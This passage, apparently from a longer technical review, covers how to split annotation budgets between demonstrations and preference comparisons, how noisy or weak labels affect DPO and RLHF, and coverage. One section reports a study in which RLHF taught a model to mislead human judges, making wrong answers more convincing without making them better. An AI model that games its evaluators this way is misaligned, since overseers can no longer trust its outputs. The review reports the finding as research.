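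The estimate is probably too high because it assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. If they share a bias toward long answers, they will agree more often without being right more often.

#### Getting more from each reading

Annotators spend most of a comparison reading, so they can provide more information with little extra effort. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, annotators also marked the passages they liked and disliked. With the marking, each pair of answers took 455 seconds, only 9% longer than a plain comparison. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each rewrite gave another pair for training.

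The average was 10.4 training pairs instead of one. Because the rewritten answers overlap heavily, ten of these pairs are less useful than ten comparisons of unrelated answers, but together they took only 36 extra seconds of an annotator's time.

### Splitting a budget between the stages

With a fixed budget, every demonstration a developer buys leaves less money for comparisons. To find the best split, Raghavendra and colleagues did more than 1,000 training runs on four tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, answering general requests helpfully, following precise instructions and solving school mathematics problems. Their budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples. For each budget, they tested mixes in which demonstrations made up 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the examples and comparisons made up the rest.

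The researchers used Llama and Qwen base models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. Each model went through supervised fine-tuning and then DPO or, in some runs, KTO, a related method that can learn from single answers marked as good or bad. To compare the stages fairly, the researchers used the same kind of source for both stages within each task, either people or models. They first assumed that every example cost the same.

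Supervised fine-tuning alone worked best with fewer than 1,000 examples. With more, models generally did better when comparisons made up a larger share of the examples, and three comparisons per demonstration was often a good ratio.

On three of the tasks, training on 5,000 examples (1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 comparisons) worked as well as training on 20,000 (15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons). The extra demonstrations apparently added almost nothing. In mathematics, however, even the best split was only modestly better than demonstrations alone.

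#### The cold-start problem

When Raghavendra and colleagues skipped demonstrations and ran DPO directly on base models, small models hardly improved on any task. Larger ones eventually got better at summarizing and following instructions, but made only modest progress in mathematics. The researchers call this the cold-start problem.

Spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning before DPO largely solved the problem, improving results by 15% to 20% on GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems. The effect on instruction following was more gradual.

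One problem shows what went wrong. Two pairs of heels, one at $33 and the other at twice that price, together cost $5 less than a pair of boots, so the boots cost $104. Llama 3.1 8B gave these answers:

| Training | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | $200, with no working |
| 1,000 demonstrations | $94, after clear steps in which it subtracted the $5 instead of adding it |
| 10,000 comparisons | None; it repeated the same line of working |
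| 1,000 demonstrations, then 9,000 comparisons | $104, after clear steps |

The researchers read 50 answers from each model and found the same pattern. The base model often gave only a number or a phrase, even when the instructions asked for numbered steps. DPO alone made it write more steps, but these tended to ramble and did not follow the required format. Answers averaged 568 characters after DPO alone, compared with 446 when fine-tuning on 1,000 demonstrations came first and 457 in the training data.

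Raghavendra and colleagues think this happens because DPO penalizes moving away from the starting model, and the base model rarely answers in steps. Lowering β, which weakens the penalty, improved the model's mathematics slightly. Supervised fine-tuning gives DPO a starting model that already answers in the right format.

The choice of answers for the mathematics comparisons may also have contributed. The answers came from a Llama model already fine-tuned on 1,000 demonstrations, so they resembled the SFT models' answers more than the base model's. The experiment therefore can't show how well the base model would have learned from comparisons of its own answers.

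#### When the prices differ

The researchers then repeated the analysis for mathematics and instruction following, varying the price of a demonstration from one-fifth to ten times that of a comparison. If a demonstration costs five times as much as a comparison, for example, the price of 1,000 demonstrations would buy 5,000 comparisons.

At most of these prices, it was best to buy some demonstrations first and spend most of the remaining money on comparisons. Spending a larger share on demonstrations was better only when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons.

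Raghavendra and colleagues put the actual ratio of demonstration cost to comparison cost at 2:1 for data from GPT-4o and between 2:1 and 1:1 for human data. But their prices for human data, $0.50 to $1.00 for a demonstration and $0.67 for a comparison, give about 0.75:1 to 1.5:1. The tested prices also exclude both scraped summaries, which cost far less than a fifth of a comparison, and expert answers, which may cost more than ten times as much as a comparison.

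#### Limits of the experiments

All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and none was trained with PPO or any other method that collects new answers during training. On-policy data made a large difference in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, so a budget for repeated rounds of comparisons might need a different split.

Each model was also trained and tested on a single task. A general assistant needs demonstrations of many kinds of request, so it could be worth buying more of them. GPT-4o produced some of the data and judged the summaries and general answers, so its biases may have affected the results.

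The researchers treated prompts as free and ignored the cost of computing. Ignoring computing costs is reasonable for these methods, since fine-tuning on 10,000 examples took about an hour on a GPU that rented for $1.75. It would not be reasonable for PPO at the scale of the 2020 summarization study.

### How much the exact split matters

The budget may not need to be split very precisely. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, tested the same five splits on similar tasks, using both DPO and GRPO and models of up to 14 billion parameters. They looked for the best split and for others that performed nearly as well.

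On most tasks, the budget splits that achieved at least 90% of the best score covered 55% to 75% of the possible range. This share was generally larger for larger models and when demonstrations cost more than comparisons. The tests included prices for demonstrations up to ten times those for comparisons. The tests with different prices left out splits with no demonstrations because these consistently did worse.

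Wang and colleagues suggest testing the five splits on the smallest model in a family, using the full budget. The developer then finds the range of splits that score within 5% or 10% of the best and uses its midpoint for the larger model. In their experiments with models of 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, the midpoint was within the chosen tolerance 94% of the time when that tolerance was 5%, and 97% of the time when it was 10%.

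These tolerances are generous. If the best accuracy is 80%, a split that gives 72% is still within 10% of it. Performance improves slowly as data increase, so a difference of a few points can take much more data to make up. A wide range of splits can therefore be acceptable without contradicting the earlier finding that a good split can be worth several times as much data.

Wang and colleagues also excluded budgets below 5,000 examples because the results were noisy, so they did not retest the advantage that supervised fine-tuning alone had at small budgets. They scored summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. Stiennon and colleagues had found that ROUGE agreed with annotators about half the time on summaries from their human-feedback model, no better than chance. The summarization results are therefore weak evidence about summary quality.

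### Human or AI comparisons for the same money

Banerjee and colleagues studied whether to buy a few human comparisons or many AI ones. They trained three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer general requests and to summarize. They used each comparison in both stages, first training the model to imitate the winning answers, then running DPO on the full pairs. A developer who buys comparisons can therefore get demonstrations at no extra cost, although each demonstration is only as good as the better of the two answers.

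At the prices used, $100 bought 76 human comparisons or about 9,800 AI-made pairs for general requests. Most of the benefit from the AI-made pairs came within the first few hundred dollars, after which the models stopped improving or got worse. Human comparisons from HelpSteer3, an Nvidia data set, hardly helped at budgets of up to $1,000. At $13,000, which bought 10,000 comparisons, they gave better results than the AI-made pairs for two of the three models.

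On summarization, the human comparisons never caught up, and at first they made Qwen 2.5 7B worse. A judge preferred its summaries to the reference summaries 41% of the time before training, but only 20% of the time after training on 230 human comparisons. It took about 6,000 comparisons, costing $7,800, to get back to the original level.

Combining human and AI-made pairs didn't help either. When the researchers split $13,000 between them, with 95% to 99% going to human data, the average result was almost always worse than with the better source alone. AI-made pairs are so cheap that even when 90% of the money for general requests goes to human comparisons, they outnumber the human ones by about 14 to 1.

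Some human comparisons are free, but training on them can make a model worse. The Stanford Human Preferences data set treats a Reddit comment as better than an earlier one if it received a higher score. Models trained on this data set ended up worse than the base models without that training. A comment's score also reflects its humour and visibility, and forum comments differ from an assistant's answers.

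These results favour AI feedback for small budgets, but they also relied on a language model as the judge. In a check of just 50 comparisons per task, the judge agreed with two of the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other. It may still share preferences with the model that labelled the AI-made pairs. Developers of the most advanced models still treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage, according to Lambert, even though academic experiments often find AI feedback about as good.

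The low price of AI-made pairs also depends on earlier spending. An SFT version of Tülu 3, trained on a large set of demonstrations, wrote the answers. Banerjee and colleagues' prices include the cost of using this model but not the cost of creating it.

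## When the human data are unreliable

Mistakes in demonstrations and comparisons do less harm when they are random than when many of them are in the same direction. Suppose ten people each work out 17 × 24. Six write the correct answer, 408, and the other four each make a different mistake. A model that imitates them perfectly gives 408 a probability of 0.6 and each wrong answer 0.1, so its most probable answer is correct. If six of the ten make the same mistake instead, its most probable answer is wrong, and more demonstrations from the same people won't help.

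If careful annotators prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and random slips reverse a fraction ε of their judgements, A wins a comparison with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)p. With p at 0.9 and ε at 0.2, A still wins 74% of the time. But its lead is smaller, and measuring it equally well takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons, which is about 2.8 times as many when 20% of the labels are wrong, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%.

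Collecting more data does not correct a systematic error. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), an AI judge passed 39.9% of the attempts at a task that people had marked as failures, but failed only 1.8% of those that people had passed. More verdicts from the same judge would be just as lenient. Some disagreement also comes from differences in outlook rather than error. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes part of the disagreement between mental health experts to their different clinical philosophies, which averaging cannot reconcile.

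### How much random noise comparisons tolerate

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) estimate in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* that 20% to 40% of the comparisons used to train language models are wrong, meaning that a better judge would reverse them. To measure the effect, they had a large reward model label pairs of answers from a small SFT model and treated those labels as correct. They then introduced errors into the labels at a chosen rate and trained the SFT model on them with DPO.

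When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, raising that share by 10 percentage points lowered the trained model's win rate against the SFT model by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. This roughly fits the formula above, in which going from 10% to 20% wrong labels multiplies the comparisons needed by 1.8, and going from 35% to 45% multiplies them by 9. Training still improved the model when 45% of the labels were wrong, but made it worse at 50%, when the labels contained no information.

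The researchers tried three patterns of error: mistakes equally likely on every pair, mistakes more likely on close pairs, and random errors in each answer's score. At the same error rate, all three did similar harm. None consistently favoured one kind of answer, so the experiment shows little about shared biases.

Discarding doubtful pairs helped against two of the error patterns. With a suitable threshold, the model improved even though filtering removed more than half the data. Filtering did not help when errors were equally likely on every pair, because the clear pairs that remained had the same error rate. The filter also used the same reward model that defined the correct preferences, so a developer with an imperfect reward model should expect a smaller gain.

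Another approach is to correct the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version for labels that random slips reverse at a known rate ε:

loss = ((1 − ε) L(w, l) − ε L(l, w)) / (1 − 2ε)

L(w, l) is the ordinary DPO loss for the recorded label, and L(l, w) is the loss if the label were reversed. When the corrected loss is averaged over correct and reversed labels, the unwanted terms cancel and leave the loss for the true label. As ε approaches 0.5, the denominator approaches zero and the correction breaks down. The guide puts most real noise rates between 5% and 20%, well below the range that Gao, Alon and Metzler report.

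Methods that protect against noisy labels can do worse when the labels are clean. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), plain DPO did better than two robust versions on clean labels and worse than both on noisy ones. *PLC-DPO* (2026) notes that most existing methods reweight, soften or remove doubtful pairs, so they do not directly handle pairs whose label should be reversed or recorded as a tie.

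### Faulty demonstrations and weak judges together

People who lack the skill for a hard task may give both poor demonstrations and unreliable comparisons. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, studied this by having small models supervise larger ones on school mathematics, database queries and instruction following, including refusing unsafe requests. The answers to these tasks were known or easy to judge.

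They fine-tuned a small model on correct demonstrations for half the prompts, then had it write demonstrations for the other half. They also trained the same small base model as a judge, to tell correct demonstrations from poor answers. In two of the four set-ups, a model with 2 billion parameters supervised one with 7 billion. In the other two, the larger model had 70 billion parameters and its supervisor had 2 or 7 billion. The supervisors' errors tended to be systematic rather than random, because they came from repeated failures of reasoning.

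After supervised fine-tuning on the faulty demonstrations, the larger model outperformed its teacher in every set-up, an effect called weak-to-strong generalization. Burns and colleagues had described it in 2023, when GPT-4 fine-tuned on labels from GPT-2 outperformed GPT-2. This probably happens because the larger model has already learned the relevant concepts in pretraining, so the labels only need to indicate which ones to use. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) builds a mathematical model on this assumption.

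The larger models also learned some of their teachers' mistakes, and they performed much worse than the same base models trained on correct demonstrations. The comparison stage was supposed to close this gap. In each round of DPO, the model wrote six answers to each prompt and the judge compared them in three pairs. The researchers trained on only the 15% of comparisons the judge was most confident about. In mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 36% accuracy after one round, compared with 32% when it was trained on all the comparisons.

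Even with this selection, DPO added little or nothing in any of the set-ups. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy in mathematics. It includes two losses designed for noisy labels, cDPO and rDPO (the corrected loss above), and the researchers' alternative, iterative label refinement.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
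| cDPO | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
| rDPO | 35.7% | 34.9% | 33.9% | 33.9% |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

The robust losses hardly helped, probably because they assume random slips.

### Why DPO could not repair the errors

Ye and colleagues repeated the mathematics experiment with a perfect judge, which checked every answer against the correct one. DPO now improved the model whether the supervised stage had used all the unreliable demonstrations or only the correct ones, though it was less effective after the full set. Comparisons can therefore correct some of what a model learned from bad demonstrations if the judge is reliable.

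The researchers then varied β, the strength of the KL penalty. With the perfect judge, a weaker penalty gave better results. With the weak judge, a weak penalty led to over-optimization, and the model improved only when the penalty was suitably strong. But a strong penalty also keeps the model close to the SFT model and its mistakes.

A simplified example shows the conflict. Suppose the SFT model uses a wrong method on some type of problem 90% of the time, and the judge prefers the right method in 70% of comparisons. At the DPO optimum, the odds of the right method are multiplied by exp(0.85/β), where 0.85 is the natural log of 70/30. The model's use of the right method rises from 10% to only 13% if β is 3, but to 65% if β is 0.3.

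Now suppose that on another kind of problem the SFT model is right 90% of the time, but the judge prefers the wrong method in 70% of comparisons. With β at 0.3, training increases the model's use of the wrong method from 10% to 65%. Any single β that corrects the first error also creates this one.

Gao, Alon and Metzler found that a stronger KL penalty did not help against noise and sometimes hurt. Whether the penalty helps may depend on the type of noise. When errors are random, the comparisons still favour the better answer on average, so holding the model close to the SFT model mostly wastes useful information. When a judge is consistently wrong about some answers, moving further from the SFT model makes those answers worse.

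### Iterative label refinement

Ye and colleagues propose using the comparisons to improve the demonstrations instead of the model. Each round has five steps:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the base model on each half.
3. Have each copy answer the prompts from the half it did not train on. On its own prompts, it would tend to repeat the mistakes it had just learned.
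4. Ask the judge to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration. If the new answer wins, it replaces the demonstration. The researchers allowed at most 15% of the demonstrations to change in one round, starting with those about which the judge was most confident.
5. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on the whole revised set.

Each round restarts from the base model, so the resulting model can differ greatly from the first SFT model without long optimization against the judge. A wrong judgement adds one bad demonstration to the data, and the good ones can outweigh it.

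The method does need a judge. When the researchers replaced demonstrations with new answers without comparing them, performance fell on every task. A weak judge can be enough at first, because the new answers are often better than the old ones. If exactly one of the two answers is correct for each of 100 prompts, and the judge picks the correct one 70% of the time, about 70 demonstrations will be correct afterwards, ignoring the 15% limit. This is a large gain if 40 were correct before, no gain if 70 were, and a loss if 80 were. A judge of fixed quality should therefore become less useful as the data improve, which may be why accuracy in the table stopped rising after the third round.

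Iterative label refinement beat DPO in all four set-ups, and in mathematics the gain was larger for the 70-billion-parameter model. Still, the method's best result in the table is only 2.6 points above DPO's. With a perfect judge, the accuracy of the demonstrations approached or passed that of a model trained on correct answers.

#### A test with people in a hurry

The researchers also replaced the small models with online workers. The workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations, and 30 seconds to a minute for each comparison. Some demonstrations were wrong. One worker who was asked to explain a random forest, a machine-learning method, described a natural forest missing from maps. Another worker later chose a model's correct explanation to replace that demonstration.

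Over two rounds with a 70-billion-parameter model, label refinement again did better than DPO. DPO improved slowly with a strong KL penalty, but with a weak one it improved quickly and then levelled off. The results most resembled the simulations with faulty demonstrations and reliable comparisons, so the workers were probably fairly good judges even under time pressure. They accepted fewer of the model's answers in the second round, either because the new answers were no longer clearly better or because they had become harder to assess.

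The experiments tested DPO but not PPO with a separate reward model. They also used time pressure, which is only a rough substitute for a task that people cannot do. Ye and colleagues suggest combining the methods by refining the demonstrations for several rounds and then applying DPO or PPO.

### Weak answers can still make good comparisons

Comparisons between poor answers can still be useful for training. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, using pairs in which both answers came from models weaker than the one they were training. They compared supervised fine-tuning on the better answer with DPO on the pair. The table shows average scores on eight tests.

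| Model | Before | SFT on the better answers | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards the weak answers it is trained on, whereas DPO moves it in the direction of the difference between two such answers. In a simple experiment with bold section headings, Llama 3.2 3B started with an average of 5.9 headings per answer. Fine-tuning on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1, with almost every word becoming a heading, even though the preferred answers had fewer headings than the model's original average.

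The approach also worked at a realistic scale. Geng and colleagues started from the 8-billion-parameter SFT version of Tülu 3 and trained it to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The model's average score on 11 tests rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 comparisons, which used much larger models and GPT-4o as the judge, gave 63.0.

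The larger model's answer was automatically labelled as better, without anyone judging the individual pairs. GPT-4o agreed with this rule 80.5% of the time, so perhaps a fifth of the labels were wrong, but the rule still favoured the better answer on average. In a simplified mathematical model, the researchers proved that this is usually enough to improve the student, because the weaker models' remaining errors rarely match the student's own.

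This seems to contradict DPO's failure in Ye and colleagues' experiments, but the conditions differed. Tülu 3's supervised stage had used strong demonstrations, so there were fewer learned errors to undo. The labels also came from a reliable difference between two models, while the weak judge in Ye and colleagues' experiments had to assess answers from a more capable model. Low-quality answers may therefore do less harm than a judge that prefers the worse answer.

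Delta learning has limits. Gains were smaller when the preferred answers came from a model much weaker than the student. The student got worse when it was trained to prefer a 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of models with 14 or 32 billion parameters. During that training, the student became less likely to produce either answer in a pair, though both were better than what it usually wrote.

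### Errors that people do not catch

The comparison stage can make judging harder. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model had answered questions about long passages or solved programming problems correctly. RLHF made the model more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the questions and 18.3% for the programs. Training on new comparisons from the same people would reward the errors they had missed.

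Noticing an error may not be enough either. For *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI ratings of teaching videos, researchers planted mistakes in the AI's output and showed it to experts. The experts agreed with the mistakes much less than with correct output. Yet they revised only 21% of their own ratings after seeing a mistake, compared with 17% after seeing correct output. Developers who give annotators an AI assistant therefore need to check both whether the annotators can spot its errors and what they finally record.

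### Filtering and correcting weak labels

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues continued the search for ways to train better students from weak teachers. They measured progress by the share of the performance gap recovered, which is 0 if the student only matches its teacher and 1 if it matches a student trained on correct labels. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people prefer. Two of the researchers reached 0.23 after a week of tuning known methods, while a team of AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days.

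One of the agents' methods kept the half of the examples whose labels best fit patterns in the stronger model's internal representations, and recovered 0.75 of the gap. Another estimated where the teacher was likely to be wrong and adjusted those labels, recovering 0.78. When the researchers tried the second method on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, it gained half a point, which was within the noise. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring without limit, so their scores may overstate how well the methods work elsewhere.

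Work on verifiable rewards has produced similar filters for answers that a model labels itself. TraPO, a method that *DE-Venus* (2026) describes, tracks how often the model gives its own majority answer to each problem during training. It excludes problems on which this rate develops differently than it does on problems with checked answers. Sometimes it is better to leave out doubtful labels altogether, as in *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), where several methods worked better when they trained only on problems labelled by annotators than when they also trained on many that the model had labelled itself.

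### Can comparisons repair cheap demonstrations?

A developer who starts with cheap, noisy demonstrations and plans to fix the model later relies on the judges not sharing the demonstrators' weaknesses. The Reddit summaries met this condition fairly well. Their writers were often careless, but trained annotators could read the post and see what a summary had missed. But a person who can't solve a mathematics problem may both write a wrong solution and accept one.

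An automatic reward can replace a good judge. *RECIPE* (2026) trained models to plan the next steps of a practical task, using noisy descriptions extracted from instructional videos. Supervised fine-tuning on this text scored 27.9 on the kind of data used in training and 28.1 on a new data set. Reinforcement learning with an automatic reward scored lower on the first, at 26.1, but higher on the second, at 37.6.

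Better demonstrations can also make the later stage more tolerant of noise. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran reinforcement learning with an automatic check, but replaced the correct answers to some problems with the model's own most common wrong answer. Most models tolerated errors in 30% of the problems. Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science when 70% were wrong, while Llama models did worse when 50% or more were wrong. In mathematics, the Llama models learned the wrong answers almost as fast as the right ones.

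The researchers then tried to make a small Llama model more robust before reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning it on 43,500 worked solutions helped when training problems were scarce, but fine-tuning on final solutions without the reasoning did not. When 70% of the answers were wrong, the model improved substantially only if it had had both the fine-tuning on worked solutions and further pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematics.

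## Why supervised training comes first, and whether the stages can be merged

Developers run the supervised stage first because the comparison stage works best with a model that already gives some good answers. If annotators compared two of GPT-3's continuations of the moon-landing prompt, they might have to choose between a list of exercises about gravity and one about evolution, and their choice would not show how to explain the moon landing. Two answers from an SFT model will usually both attempt the task, so annotators can choose based on clarity or accuracy.

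The reward model usually starts as a copy of the SFT model and learns from comparisons of answers like the SFT model's, so its scores should be most reliable when reinforcement learning begins.

The SFT model is also the reference point for the KL penalty. Suppose the base model answers an instruction 0.1% of the time and the SFT model does so 90% of the time. If the penalty were measured from the base model, a policy that answered 90% of the time would have a KL divergence of at least 5.9, even if its answers were no better. For that policy to be optimal, answering would need about 9.1β more reward than not answering, where β is the penalty's coefficient. If the penalty is measured from the SFT model, answering 90% of the time adds nothing to it.

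Finally, the SFT model provides coverage, meaning that it already gives good answers a usable probability. An answer with zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward, and a very rare one is nearly as hard to learn because the policy seldom samples it. A group of eight samples has a 0.8% chance of containing a good answer if that answer's probability is 0.001, and an 83% chance if it is 0.2.

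Poor coverage matters most when the reward is pass or fail. If all eight answers fail, each answer's reward equals the group's average, so GRPO gets no training signal from them. A reward model trained on comparisons can still score one bad answer above another, which gives the policy a signal to learn from.

### The theory of coverage

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, give coverage a mathematical definition. Let π be a policy that gives good answers, and let π̂ be the model whose coverage we want to measure. For a random prompt and an answer y drawn from π,

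Cov_N = probability that π(y) / π̂(y) ≥ N

This is how often a good answer is at least N times less likely under the model than under the good policy, so a lower value means better coverage.

Suppose each prompt has one correct answer, which π always gives. The model gives the correct answer with probability 1/4 on 40% of prompts, 1/10 on 30%, 1/100 on 20% and 1/10,000 on the other 10%. The table compares Cov_N with the failure rate of best-of-n sampling, assuming a checker that always finds the correct answer if it is among the samples.

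| Draws (N) | Cov_N | Prompts with no correct answer among N draws |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60% | 45% |
| 50 | 30% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 9% |

Chen and colleagues prove that, with pass-or-fail rewards, about N draws are enough to bring best-of-n sampling within roughly Cov_N of the good policy's reward. They also prove that best-of-n sampling cannot succeed without good coverage. The relation between coverage and reinforcement learning is less well understood.

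The analysis of how models acquire coverage assumes that some model of the type being trained could match the training data's distribution exactly, and that the data contain good answers with at least some minimum probability. If the demonstrations never solve a certain type of problem, training on them can't be expected to provide coverage of it.

A lower next-token loss does not guarantee better coverage. The loss depends on the average logarithm of π/π̂, whereas coverage depends on how often that ratio is very large. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence from the data kept falling, but coverage sometimes got worse. For large numbers of draws, coverage predicted success better than KL divergence did.

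#### Coverage for DPO and for reinforcement learning

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) show in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO needs broader coverage than RLHF with freshly sampled answers. DPO's guarantee holds only if no possible policy makes any answer more than C times as likely as the SFT model does. RLHF's guarantee requires this only of policies within a certain KL divergence of the SFT model.

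They assume that human choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with bounded rewards, and that the learned reward is accurate on average over the SFT model's answers. For RLHF, they also assume that the reward model's scores are bounded, which developers can ensure by clipping them.

The difference comes from answers that are missing from the data. Suppose the SFT model gives answers A and B but never C. DPO learns implicit rewards for A and B, which may both end up slightly too low. If each is 0.01 too low and β is 0.1, the probabilities of A and B add up to exp(−0.1), or about 0.905. The remaining 9.5% goes to C, which nobody has judged. In RLHF, the KL penalty applies to the policy's own samples, so giving C any probability would make the penalty infinite.

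Real language models give almost every possible answer a tiny probability, so some finite C usually exists. But it may be so large that DPO's guarantee is useless in practice.

Song and colleagues then developed HyPO, which adds to DPO a KL penalty on fresh, unlabelled answers. On Reddit summaries, it raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%, with GPT-4 as the judge, and reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49. PPO still had a higher win rate, but HyPO needs neither a reward model nor a value model.

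#### Tests with verifiable rewards

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tested coverage directly, using verifiable rewards instead of comparisons. The experiments rewarded models only for producing a target quotation, and models that gave the quotation too little probability at the start learned nothing. One of these models had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so a supervised stage does not guarantee coverage of every behaviour a developer wants.

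In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) trained three small models to combine simple operations. Some could perform every operation reliably but did not improve with reinforcement learning because they never sampled a complete solution. A modest amount of supervised training on complete solutions was enough for reinforcement learning to bring substantial gains.

### The Atari experiment

The 2018 Atari study by Ibarz and colleagues shows what happens when the starting point has very poor coverage. They hid the score in nine games and trained agents as follows:

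1. An expert game tester recorded several games.
2. The agent learned to imitate the recordings.
3. The agent played, and an annotator compared pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long.
4. A reward model learned from the comparisons.
5. The agent trained on the recordings again, this time with rewards from the reward model.
6. The agent continued to play and learn from the predicted rewards, while the annotator compared new clips and the reward model was updated.

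The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, and shorter schedules had half, a quarter or a sixth as many. A program made the comparisons in most runs, using the true game score, but contractors made them in some.

Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. They helped most in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q\*bert. In Q\*bert, agents with demonstrations and 1,100 comparisons outperformed agents with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. Even a fifth of the recordings, typically a single game, improved performance significantly.

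Agents trained only on comparisons made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, two games that require a lot of exploration, presumably because their clips showed little worth judging. Contractors tried to encourage exploration by preferring clips in which the agent seemed to be heading in a promising direction, but the agent often got stuck repeating useless behaviour.

In most of the other games, demonstrations made no significant difference, but in Enduro, a racing game, they hurt performance. The demonstrator was relatively poor at the game, and the trained agents outperformed humans in every set-up, so imitation probably held the agents back.

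Training on both demonstrations and comparisons beat imitation alone in seven of the nine games. In Private Eye, however, adding comparisons seriously damaged performance unless the reward model also learned from the demonstrations. To make this possible, the researchers paired early clips of the agent with clips of the human player and automatically labelled the human's as better. These labels also helped in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, but hurt in Breakout, where the human had missed the best strategy.

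The two stages overlapped, because the recorded demonstrations stayed in the agent's training data and its loss included an imitation term throughout. Phasing this term out brought no significant improvement. The experiment is therefore good evidence for starting with demonstrations, but not for dropping them once comparisons begin.

### Pipelines without a supervised stage

Developers can sometimes leave out the supervised stage because a base language model has much better coverage than an Atari agent that starts by acting at random. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic left it out for models of up to 52 billion parameters.

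Bai and colleagues instead used context distillation, which they describe as "much more like simple prompting" than supervised learning. Developers write a prompt that makes the base model behave like an assistant, then train the model to behave the same way without the prompt. Crowdworkers then talked to the models and chose the better of two replies at each turn. Later in the project, the researchers updated the reward models and policies about once a week.

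Crowdworkers preferred the resulting model's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, although the researchers caution that this may not reflect performance on real tasks. In the researchers' view, the only essential steps were collecting human feedback, fitting a reward model and reinforcement learning.

This shows that a capable assistant can be trained without human-written demonstrations. But context distillation had already taught the model to respond like an assistant, so the crowdworkers were not comparing raw continuations from a base model.

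Developers have also applied reinforcement learning directly to base models, mostly with verifiable rewards. In Wang, Wang and colleagues' *ACLArena* (2026), this raised accuracy on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, from 6.5% to 25.8%. For searching and online shopping tasks, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on successful examples, because the base model had not learned the format for using tools. Whether a supervised stage is necessary can therefore depend on the task, even for the same model.

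Skipping supervised fine-tuning may also preserve more variety in a model's answers. Qu, Bansal and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints from the middle of pretraining, which improved both the model's accuracy on a single attempt and its chance of solving a problem given many attempts. Supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning tended to concentrate probability on fewer answers.

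These results do not carry over easily to DPO on a fixed set of comparisons. In the budget study by Raghavendra and colleagues, small base models hardly improved without demonstrations. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes supervised fine-tuning as essential when a task is new to a model or the model rarely produces good samples.

### How long the supervised stage should last

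Too little supervised training leaves poor coverage, but too much can leave the model with little variety to explore. Most of the evidence comes from training with verifiable rewards. For *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU hours. They fine-tuned each model on worked mathematics solutions, trained it further using GRPO with verifiable rewards, and tested it on seven sets of problems.

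The model that scored best after supervised fine-tuning often did not score best at the end. Mistral NeMo 12B kept improving for four epochs of supervised training, but training beyond two epochs did not improve its score after GRPO. More supervised training raised Qwen3 4B's score before GRPO but lowered its score afterward. In a set of Llama 3 8B models, the score after supervised fine-tuning explained only 43% of the variation in the final score.

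The choice of demonstrations also mattered. Training on the shortest solutions raised scores quickly, probably because these solutions resembled what the model already wrote. But after GRPO, the model did significantly worse than one trained on random solutions.

In most experiments, though, two epochs on half of a set of demonstrations gave better results than one epoch on the full set, both before and after GRPO.

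#### Choosing a model by its room for improvement

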